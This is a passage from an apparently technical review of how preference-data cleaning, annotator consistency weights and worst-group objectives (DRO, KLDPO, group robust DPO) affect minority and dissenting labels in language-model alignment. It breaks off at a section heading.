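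The benchmark reports two outcome measures, neither broken down by group. The first is the average score in the table, and the second is how often, over 200 prompts, GPT-4o rates the new model's response at least as high as that of a model tuned on the uncleaned data. A reward model's scores probably reflect some of the same preferences as the committee's judgments, so removing labels that the committee rejects could raise the average score even if many of those labels were sincere. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they cannot calculate how often a method marks a sound label as unreliable. To know whether cleaning silences anyone, one would need that rate for each group of annotators.

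### Rules that keep what others drop

Researchers who select comparisons by difficulty disagree about which ones to keep. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DPO models on random halves of a dataset and measured each model's loss on the other half. On UltraFeedback, dropping the 50% of comparisons with the highest loss raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions with an AI judge.

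Gao and colleagues do not think that the dropped comparisons are mainly errors. In a second dataset, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance still fell when the model trained on them. Flipping would not fix contested comparisons either, because it only replaces one group's labels with the other's. Larger models could handle more of the difficult data, and the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Extra size can help a model learn from a rare context but not from a contested comparison, so this result suggests that some of the dropped comparisons were worth learning from.

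Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They calculate the DPO score gap with a model that someone else has already tuned, and keep the 10% of comparisons with the smallest gap. They argue that these comparisons have the largest gradients, so the model being trained learns the most from them. DPO loss rises as the gap falls, so if one model supplied both scores, the two rules would rank comparisons in the same order, and every comparison that Qi and colleagues keep would be among those that Gao and colleagues drop.

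This rule also did well in the tests reported with it. On UltraFeedback, a model trained on the tenth of the data that the rule selected had a win rate of 18.4% after correction for response length, the same as a model trained on all the data. A random tenth gave 17.5%, and a tenth chosen by a version of Gao and colleagues' method gave 16.7%.

The ranking uses signed gaps, so a gap of −2 counts as smaller than a gap of 0. Labels that conflict with the selecting model's preferences therefore rank ahead of close calls. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable because they indicate a reversed preference. In an 80–20 comparison that the model fits exactly, each minority label has a gap of about −1.4 and each majority label a gap of about 1.4. If the whole dataset consisted of such comparisons, this rule would keep only minority labels, while Gao and colleagues' rule would remove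 every minority label.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe discarding small-margin pairs, in which the two responses have similar ratings, as common practice. They confirmed that such pairs are bad for DPO by training on three subsets of 5,000 pairs each; the closer the ratings, the worse the results. They still keep the closest pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback, but use them to train the model only to imitate the preferred response.

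This approach keeps the pair but discards any disagreement about it. AI ratings decide which response counts as preferred, and the new loss doesn't use the other response. Dropping the pair would have been slightly better for someone who liked the other response.

| Rule | What DPO trains on | A label that the scoring model contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The half with the lowest loss | Among the first to go |
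| Qi and colleagues | The tenth with the smallest score gap | Among the first to stay |
| Pang and colleagues | Pairs with clearly different ratings | Cannot occur, because the ratings set the label |
| Yeh and Li's best method | Pairs that most reward models do not contradict | Removed if most of the six contradict it |

The tests differ in the models tuned, the models that supply the scores and the share of data kept, so each opposing rule may work in its own setting. But if two rules with opposite effects on dissenting labels can both improve a benchmark score, the score is little help in telling whether a rule kept those labels. A developer who picks a rule by its benchmark results also decides, probably without noticing, what happens to dissenting labels.

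### Disagreement removed from a test

Filters also shape the benchmarks that developers use to check reward models. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They wanted reward models to handle varied personal preferences, so each comparison comes with a written criterion, and the reward model must pick the better response by that criterion. Three annotators labelled every comparison. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of items because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

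This removed roughly 900 items if the 15% refers to the original set, or roughly 660 if it refers to those left after the first cut. Removing many of them may have done no harm. Because the criterion is fixed, two people who disagree about a response may differ over whether it meets the criterion rather than over values. An item with no agreed answer is also hard to score. Still, a reward model that handles contested cases badly would not score lower on this benchmark, because the cases on which these annotators disagreed were removed.

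The annotator pool was also narrow. All three were PhD students in computer science, so a preference that none of them held could not have caused a conflict.

### How estimates of noise approach 50%

Some recent papers report that much preference data is noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags examples whose labels contradict a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39.0% of Anthropic's dataset and 47.8% of SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit.

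These figures measure how hard the labels are to predict. When two possible labels are equally common, a model that has learned nothing will contradict about half of them, so an estimate of 48% is close to what the tool would report if the model could not predict SHP's labels at all. Mistakes could cause this, but so could honest disagreement or a lack of information.

Missing information probably explains some of the apparent mislabelling. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time, without seeing the alternative. They count 321,600 examples in Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training portion, which suggests that each comparison became two examples, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled, even though the annotator had compared the two correctly.

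Pan and colleagues also count disagreement as noise. They list subjective bias alongside fatigue and inattention as a source of noisy labels, and describe the highest noise estimates as severe corruption. Their remedy, SelectiveRM, ignores a fixed share of the data, choosing the examples whose labels fit worst with those of similar examples. They suggest setting that share to roughly the noise rate. A developer who did so using the Cleanlab estimate for SHP would ignore nearly half of the dataset. Pan and colleagues did not test this. They ran their main experiments on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping some of the labels themselves.

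### Who supplies the clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds a small set of labels that are treated as clean. It estimates a separate error rate for each response by comparing the noisy labels with these. Both papers allow error rates to vary between responses, but assume that every response has one true label.

Pan and colleagues give an example in which a user needs support, and one response offers practical help while the other offers empathy. They call both responses appropriate and say that neither quality always matters more. They still suppose that the true preference is for practical help, and count annotators who prefer empathy as a source of noise.

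The correction is the one described earlier for reversed labels, but with separate error rates for the two directions. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which annotators reject a response whose true label is "good", and $\nu$ the rate at which they approve one whose true label is "bad". If a share $q$ of annotators approve the response, the corrected share is

$$\frac{q-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Suppose 70% of annotators approve the practical response and 30% reject it because they wanted comfort. Whether the method treats those rejections as noise depends entirely on whom the developer asks for clean labels. If those people all approve the response, and the method estimates the error rates correctly by their standard, then $\mu=0.3$ and $\nu=0$, and the corrected approval is $0.7/0.7$, or 100%. If 30% of them also reject it, the method has no error to correct and approval stays at 70%.

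Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could get clean labels from expert audits or by having several people label the same item. In their experiments, they treated the existing labels as clean without auditing them, set aside 5%, and simulated errors in the rest. The clean labels for UltraFeedback therefore came from an AI rater. The method recovered the original labels better than 20 other denoising methods did, which is good evidence that it can undo simulated errors. The experiments could not show how it affects a human minority, because any dissent was either included in the labels treated as clean or already missing from them.

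### Why direct audits are scarce

To audit a preference filter directly, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and which labels the filter removed. Public datasets often omit the annotators' identities. Anthropic's comparisons, for example, pair a chosen transcript with a rejected one but include no annotator identifiers. Many tests of filters use synthetic preferences, which are labels that no person gave, so the data contain no human minority that a filter could silence. Three of the four datasets in Qi and colleagues' main experiments have synthetic preferences.

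Rater identifiers are not always enough to explain why a filter removes more of one group's labels than another's. If only one person rates each conversation, a researcher can detect the difference but cannot check whether other people would have chosen differently on the same prompt. The group might lose more labels because its members hold unusual views or because they ask about harder subjects.

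Screening at the hiring stage is harder still to audit, because the people who fail never enter the dataset. OpenAI gave unusual detail about its screening in its 2022 account of InstructGPT. It screened one group of contractors for agreement with its researchers and hired a separate group for evaluation without a screening test. The unscreened contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. However, both groups came from the same vendors, and agreement rates don't measure which views were missing from both. The account is also four years old and covers about 40 contractors, so it is a poor guide to how laboratories choose annotators now.

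Few audits exist, so it remains an open question whether cleaning preference data removes minority views. Lucy and colleagues found no link between filter scores and GDP, which is evidence against a bias because they had the countries and the scores and could have found one. A benchmark that does not record whose labels were removed cannot show whether cleaning removes minority views.

A developer could do a basic audit without names or demographic details by comparing the share of labels each annotator loses to a filter. Suppose the filter removes 20% of a dataset, each annotator has labelled 500 randomly assigned comparisons, and removal does not depend on who gave the label. About 95% of annotators should then lose between 16% and 24% of their labels. If some lose 40%, they are either careless or consistently disagree with what the filter treats as correct, and the developer would know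 whose work to review.

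## Telling considered minority views from error, and deciding which deserve weight

When a filter removes far more of one annotator's labels than of anyone else's, the developer needs further information to tell whether that person is careless or wants something different. If the labels turn out to reflect a considered view, the developer must also decide whether the model should learn it.

### Asking the same question twice

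Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labels as imperfect measurements. For annotator $i$, item $j$ and occasion $t$, they write the label as

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is error due to the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a slip on one occasion. They extend the model to tasks in which each annotator has their own true label for an item. A second label from the same person helps distinguish that person's true label from a slip.

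Asking people to label the same items twice can distinguish the two populations that earlier produced the same 80–20 split. If the split is real disagreement, everyone gives the same answer the second time. If it comes entirely from random mistakes, only 68% of labels repeat ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). The repeat rate can also be used to calculate the error rate needed for noise correction. If 82% of labels repeat, the error rate is 10%, and an observed 20% of dissenting labels corresponds to a true minority of 12.5%. These calculations assume that mistakes are random and that people don't remember their first answer.

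*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends self-consistency checks because they compare each annotator only with themselves, so nobody loses credit for disagreeing with the majority. For example, people have no reason to agree on a favourite ice cream flavour, but each person should give the same answer if asked twice.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing each annotator at least 15 to 20 items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. It estimates that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. If annotators see 20 comparisons twice and must give the same answer on at least 14 to pass, about 6% of people who click at random would pass, and about 5% of careful people with a 10% error rate would fail.

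However, some errors repeat. An annotator who misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again, and one who always picks the longer response without reading it will also be consistent.

### Repeated and reworded ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Some people in PRISM rated an identical response more than once, and in 44 cases their scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

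The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases (57%) were non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report. These included all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot, four as measurement problems such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled view. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the results are good evidence that people rate small talk erratically but weak evidence that their values are unstable.

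The measured rate of inconsistency depends on which pairs of ratings are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart. In their robustness check, which used the same similarity threshold on a much larger set of pairs, the rate was 55%.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so ratings of similar prompts were compared instead. On three pairs of prompts judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

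This test is reliable only if the paired prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher judged whether they were. In another of the three pairs, one prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps with no such assurance. For a pair about self-injury, the researcher counted a statement of safe intent as a real difference. An annotator who applied the same principle to the security prompts might rate them differently, and would then look inconsistent.

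### The inconsistency ratio

The paper's main results use a different measure, which involves no repeated questions. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, the inconsistency ratio is

$$I_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

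Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as evidence of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as evidence of weak or absent ones. Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful. The correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65, and the half of annotators with lower ratios gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive.

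The reported correlation could also arise without anyone's views being unstable, because the ratio penalises annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. Suppose two annotators rate 20 prompts, ten about weapons and ten about cooking. Five of the weapons prompts ask for instructions and five ask about history. A strict annotator gives all the weapons prompts 100 and the cooking prompts 0, for a ratio of 0 on weapons. A more permissive annotator gives 100 to the five requests for instructions and 0 to the rest, for a ratio of about 1.4. Both might give exactly the same ratings a month later.

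The headline effects of filtering also look too large. According to the abstract, removing inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Removing one half moves the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points. The abstract also gives 18.6% as the share of prompts on which filtering changes the majority's verdict. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. These add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. On that basis, filtering out the inconsistent half changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts. The researchers report no comparison with removing a random half, which would also change some close verdicts.

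### Whether consistency weights burden some groups

Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_a R_a\,\mathcal{L}_a,\qquad R_a=g(\text{Temp}_a,\text{Frame}_a,\text{Order}_a,\text{Cross}_a).$$

The four scores measure consistency over time, across wordings, across the order of the responses, and across items about the same value. The function $g$ could be a weighted average of the scores or their minimum. No model was trained with these weights, and the paper calls their effect on reward models an open question.

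Using each person's consistency over time, $\text{Temp}_a$, directly as their weight would remove little noise. On a choice between two responses, someone who clicks at random scores 0.5, while a careful person with a 10% error rate scores 0.82. The random clicker therefore keeps 61% of the careful person's weight. Using $2\,\text{Temp}_a-1$ instead would give them weights of 0 and 0.64.

Such weights seem fairer to minorities than weights based on agreement, and the evidence partly supports this. Race, gender, age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. But the model covered only 97 annotators, so its estimates for small groups are imprecise. The coefficient for Black annotators was 0.031, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.11. The data therefore do not rule out a gap of 0.09, which is about the typical difference between individual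 annotators.

A weight can also reduce the influence of a viewpoint without singling out any demographic group. If a developer used the inconsistency ratio, people with permissive views about harm would lose influence whatever their age or race. Weights based on consistency across exact repeats would avoid that problem but would reduce the influence of people who find the options nearly equal. That may be reasonable for that choice, but a weight attached to the person also reduces their influence on choices where their views are firm.

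The choice of repeated items also affects how reliable annotators appear. When rating two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 5% of annotators gave very different ratings, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts. A developer who gives technical or second-language prompts mainly to one group could make that group look unreliable. Giving everyone the same repeated items would reduce this risk.

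### Explanations that annotators stand by

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 items for natural language inference, deciding whether one statement makes another true, false or neither. The annotators wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

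In one item, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Keeping only the labels they still defended reduced the number of different labels across the 500 items from 878 to 749, or from 1.76 to 1.50 per item, so most of the disagreement was not error by this definition. Requiring approval from at least two of the other three annotators instead would have left only 642 labels, removing at least 107 that the annotators who gave them still defended. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when annotators judged their own labels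 and to 0.69 when their peers did. A developer who aimed for the highest agreement would therefore choose peer approval, which removes more considered dissent.

The method is slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes of combined time per item. Seeing other people's reasons may also have persuaded some annotators to give up a defensible reading. The items came from a dataset selected for disagreement, so the error rate may not apply to other datasets.

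If an annotator writes "I chose this response because it was shorter", other people can check whether it was shorter, but only the annotator can say whether they still want short responses. A developer could therefore ask peers to check the facts in an explanation and let the annotator decide whether the preference stands.

Software did not replace this process. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that existing error detectors, including some that track how a model fits each label during training, did much worse than GPT-4, which did worse than people. Newer models may do better. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement, but they concede that explanations help separate disagreement from error without doing so fully. They cite *Diverging Preferences* for the estimate that pure error accounts for less than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets.

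### Agreement within a group

When five annotators from the same community all give a label that nobody else gives, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. If each annotator made independent errors 10% of the time, all five would be wrong together on one in 100,000 comparisons.

Researchers can test whether a grouping of annotators matters by comparing it with random groups of the same annotators. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) did this for English speakers in several countries. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups, so some of the disagreement was associated with country.

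Agreement within a group can support a dissenting label, but lack of agreement shouldn't count against it, because a rule that keeps only labels shared within a group would silence that group's own dissenters. Group members can also share a mistake, such as the same misreading of a translated instruction. Checking for agreement also requires several labels from each group on the same item.

### Votes against an acceptable response

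Even a careful, repeatable choice may not express a value that conflicts with the majority's. If someone likes two responses but must choose one, the label records their choice but not their approval of the other response.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysian participants prompts about local culture, language and policy, each with three responses. Instead of making participants choose one response, they asked whether each was acceptable and why. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. In 70% of the 321 judgments, the person accepted more than one response. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

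The second figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that participants accepted many responses, but not that they agreed on which ones. The 70% figure doesn't depend on agreement between people, but it comes from a small sample and from prompts chosen because opinions might differ.

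Suppose 70 annotators choose response A and 30 choose B. If all 100 find both acceptable, a model that always gives A never gives anyone an unacceptable answer. If the 30 find A offensive, the same model always gives them an offensive answer. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so a quality weight would treat them the same way. Asking annotators whether the response they rejected was also acceptable could distinguish the two cases. Letting them record a tie would also help, since a tie, as Xu and colleagues point out, expresses indifference rather than disagreement.

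Acceptability is a weak standard, though. If the same people always get responses they can merely tolerate, they are at a disadvantage, even if nobody has overridden a value they hold deeply.

### The case for excluding some views

Some views pass every test described so far. An annotator may call a racist threat harmless, give the same label a month later, defend their reason for it, and have friends who agree. Whether the model should learn from that label is a moral and political question.

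In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) think that dataset builders may exclude such views if they document the choice. They ask builders which perspectives a dataset should privilege, which would be harmful to include, and how the builders screened those out. In a hypothetical example, a team collecting toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets recruits people who have experienced online harassment, and excludes annotators who do not label several unambiguously toxic tweets as toxic.

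The argument is that the data should help a moderation tool protect the people whom abuse harms, and that someone who takes part in hateful communities is a poor guide to doing that. The hypothetical team tells annotators to expect disagreement and asks for their personal judgment, so the rule applies only to the clearest cases. The rule's weakness is that the team decides which cases are clear, and its members may share a blind spot.

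*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a broader limit, a non-negotiable floor of competence pursued within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, models should adapt to different values, for example on individualism or directness. Below it, the number of people who hold a preference doesn't matter, so the floor can override majorities as well as minorities. Under this proposal, for example, the developer should train on the truth even if most annotators prefer a flattering falsehood.

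One of the paper's examples shows that the four aims exclude less than they seem to. The paper objects to a model that endorses hitting children, and cites an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary. It also notes that such punishment remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. The accuracy requirement excludes the false claim that physical punishment does no harm, but not the judgment of a parent who knows the evidence and still approves. A developer who wants to exclude that judgment needs a further principle, such as protecting people who cannot consent.

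### The case for keeping disagreement

Xu and colleagues argue that preserving disagreement is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Researchers once treated disagreement as noise, and many now treat it as a signal that can improve a model. But a developer who values dissenting labels only as a signal has no reason to keep them if removing them raises a benchmark score.

They also worry that because language models can affect users' decisions and political beliefs, the choice of whose preferences count has effects far beyond the annotators. When a system must give one answer, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

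Whoever defines quality has power over annotators before any weight is calculated. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. The people who commission the work decide whether it is good enough, and workers often try to guess what those people want. An annotator with an unusual view thus has a financial reason to hide it. Asking the same question again wouldn't reveal this, because the annotator can make the same guess twice.

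Kazeev and Phan have a good reply to the complaint that a floor is undemocratic. They argue that preference data reflects whichever people the annotation budget happened to reach, rather than a vote, so leaving it unchanged gives the result no special legitimacy. They answer the charge that their aims are culturally Western by saying that every defence comes from some tradition, but that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, while views on gender roles cannot.

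That answer is convincing for facts but less so for competence, because someone has to choose which outcome to aim for. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that advice on education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and would leave the choice to the user. Defenders of disagreement can also accept excluding some views from training without agreeing to erase them from the record. Xu and colleagues want developers to release every annotator's labels, which would let others apply a different rule to the same data.

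### Stated exclusions and accidental ones

Neither argument for exclusion justifies a loss threshold, because the loss depends on how well the model predicts a label, regardless of what the label expresses. Suppose 40% of annotators consider a threat against a politician a harmless joke, and on another post 10% object to a slur that only their community recognises. If the model predicts both splits accurately, the earlier rule that drops labels with a loss above 1 keeps the 40% and removes the 10%, which is the opposite of what a developer who wanted to protect people from abuse would do.

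Critics can also examine a stated rule by asking who chose the test tweets, how many annotators failed, and whether members of one group failed more often. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. A published rule can still be unfair, or even openly bigoted, but people who lose influence under a loss threshold may never know it.

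Stated rules can still remove too much. Excluding an annotator for one view about abuse also discards their labels on recipes, tax questions and answer length, which nobody has given a reason to ignore. If the annotator failed a test because of that view, removing only the labels that the stated reason applies to would do less damage. An annotator who failed because they weren't reading is unreliable on recipes too. Repeating a few comparisons on unrelated topics would help the developer tell the two cases apart.

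## Worst-group objectives in theory and in tests

Loss thresholds and Dr. DPO give badly fitted comparisons less weight, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives them more because it trains for the worst case. DRO should therefore help a minority whose labels fit badly. It should also give more weight to labels entered by mistake, and how much more depends on whether it weights single comparisons or whole groups of annotators.

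### The 80–20 comparison under worst-case weights

KLDPO, a method from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, weights single comparisons. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, which is Dr. DPO's rule with the sign of the loss reversed. In the 80–20 comparison, when the model gives A a probability of 80%, the weights at $\tau=1$ are 1.25 for each majority label and 5 for each minority label. As the model moves towards B, the minority's loss falls and its extra weight shrinks. The two sides balance when the odds for A are

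$$o=4^{\tau/(\tau+1)}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the odds are 2 to 1, so the minority's share of the fitted preferences rises from 20% to 33%. Smaller values of $\tau$ bring the share closer to 50%, but no value raises it above that. The KLDPO benchmark tests used values between 0.005 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the share would be 47%.

A worst-group objective minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst. Suppose the annotators who prefer B form one group, and the model cannot see which group it is answering. If the model gives A probability $p$, the majority's loss is $-\ln p$ and the minority's is $-\ln(1-p)$. The higher loss is minimised at $p=0.5$, where both are 0.69. Compared with $p=0.8$, the minority's loss falls from 1.61 and the majority's rises from 0.22.

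Neither rule makes B the usual answer. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to give either response, fitted odds of 2 to 1 become about 1,000 to 1 in the tuned model. Those odds are far lower than the million to one without weights, but a user would still hardly ever see B. An even split gives a score gap of zero, so tuning leaves the starting model's odds unchanged. If the starting model gave A nine times out of ten, the tuned model does too.

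If the 20% are all mistakes, KLDPO still raises their share to 33%, because the data are identical. A worst-group objective would also raise their share to half if they all came from one group of careless annotators. It does better if 20% of the labels in each group are mistakes, because the groups then have equal losses, neither gains weight, and the share of mistakes stays at 20%.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

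Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) tried to protect minorities without this information in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They considered products such as speech recognisers, where people with a minority accent get poor results and stop using the product. The next model is then trained on less data from them and serves them worse.

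Their method uses the fact that any group is itself a reweighted version of the data. If a group supplies a fifth of the examples, multiplying its weights by five and setting all the others to zero leaves only that group. DRO over a large enough set of reweightings therefore has a worst case at least as bad as the loss of any group of that size. Hashimoto and colleagues measure the size of the set by chi-squared divergence, and use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ to protect groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The training problem becomes

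$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]}+\eta,$$

where $C$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no effect, and the further an example's loss exceeds $\eta$, the more it counts.

To test the method, they trained autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. About 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers then retyped tweets in one dialect or the other with a model's help and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while both fell slightly for Standard American English. This is good evidence that DRO can help with a rare context, but it provides little evidence about contested comparisons,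 because the two groups of workers were retyping different tweets, not disagreeing about the same one.

Mistakes are a much bigger problem for this method than the autocomplete test suggests. A developer who wants to protect groups of 20% or more would use a radius of 16. If 98% of the labels on every comparison favour A and the other 2% are mistakes, that radius is large enough to include a version of the data in which mistakes make up half the labels. The model with the best worst-case performance then chooses between the two options at random.

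Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Classical robust statistics discards outliers, while their method gives them more weight, and an attacker's bad data can easily resemble a minority group. They leave open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such data. The earlier argument about dissent and error suggests that none can when comparisons are contested and labels are anonymous.

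Errors can outnumber sincere labels among comparisons that a model fits poorly, as they did in the worst-fitted fifth of ROPO's test data. Giving that fifth extra weight would mainly have increased the influence of errors.

### Group robust preference optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) uses groups that the developer can name, such as countries or teams within a company. The method is abbreviated GRPO, which usually stands for an unrelated algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It minimizes the DPO loss of the worst-off group. Each group $g$ has a weight $\alpha_g$, the weights add up to 1, and training repeats four steps.

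1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset of $N$ comparisons. Large groups come up more often.
2. Add the name of the annotator's group to the prompt and calculate the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the model on that comparison, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

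In the 80–20 comparison, with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1, drawing a minority label with a loss of 1.61 raises the minority's weight from 50% to 69%. Drawing a majority label with a loss of 0.22 raises the majority's weight to only 50.7%. The algorithm draws majority labels four times as often, but the factor $N/N_g$ cancels this out, so a group's weight grows according to its average loss, not its number of labels. The multiplications also accumulate, so a group that the model fitted badly early in training keeps some extra weight later.

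Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps, so quadrupling the steps halves the bound on the remaining gap. The proof requires a convex, bounded loss, as when a developer tunes only the last layer of a language model. The bound also grows as the smallest group shrinks. If that group falls from 20% of the data to 5%, the bound doubles, because the group's examples are drawn rarely and given large multipliers, which makes training noisier.

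Adding the group's name to the prompt probably matters more than the weights. It lets a model give each kind of user a different answer where their preferences conflict, much as in the screen-reader example. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest KL-penalized reward for the worst-off group is also optimal under ordinary training, provided the group is in the prompt and the policy is unrestricted. The weights therefore make a difference only when the model is too small, the data too scarce or the training too short to fit every group. The developer also has to know each user's group when the model is in use, to include it in the prompt.

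The first tests used two synthetic groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80%, the worst-group method did slightly better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights changed nothing, and the worst-group method had a lower worst-case loss. Its gains were clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. In one alternative set-up, however, the squared-loss version overfitted, and its worst-case reward error was larger than that of the matching method without group weights.

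### Which countries were worst off

The test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on data from five countries. Each prompt named a country and asked for the opinion of people there. The country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a random other answer was the rejected one.

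Over five runs, the method gave the worst-off country lower loss and higher accuracy than the same training without group weights, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It raised the weights of groups 2 and 5 and lowered those of the other three. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, the two worst-off were Egypt and Japan.

| Group | Country | Comparisons | Weight during training |
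|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nigeria | 572 | Fell |
| 2 | Egypt | 570 | Rose |
| 3 | India | 376 | Fell |
| 4 | China | 309 | Fell |
| 5 | Japan | 712 | Rose |

On that reading, Japan had the most data, and the two smallest groups were not the ones the model served badly, so label counts are a poor guide to which groups need help. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the original model, which ranked the answers less accurately for groups 2 and 5 even before preference tuning. Weighting groups by inverse size would have shifted weight towards China and India and away from one or both of the countries that needed it.

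The experiment did not measure effects on minorities within a country. If 55% of people in Egypt chose one answer and 45% another, the training data recorded the majority's answer as Egypt's preference, and the minority's answer was left out before any weighting. The experiment also used unweighted training as its baseline, and nobody has yet shown what happens when a developer applies a quality filter first and a worst-group objective afterwards.

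### MaxMin-RLHF

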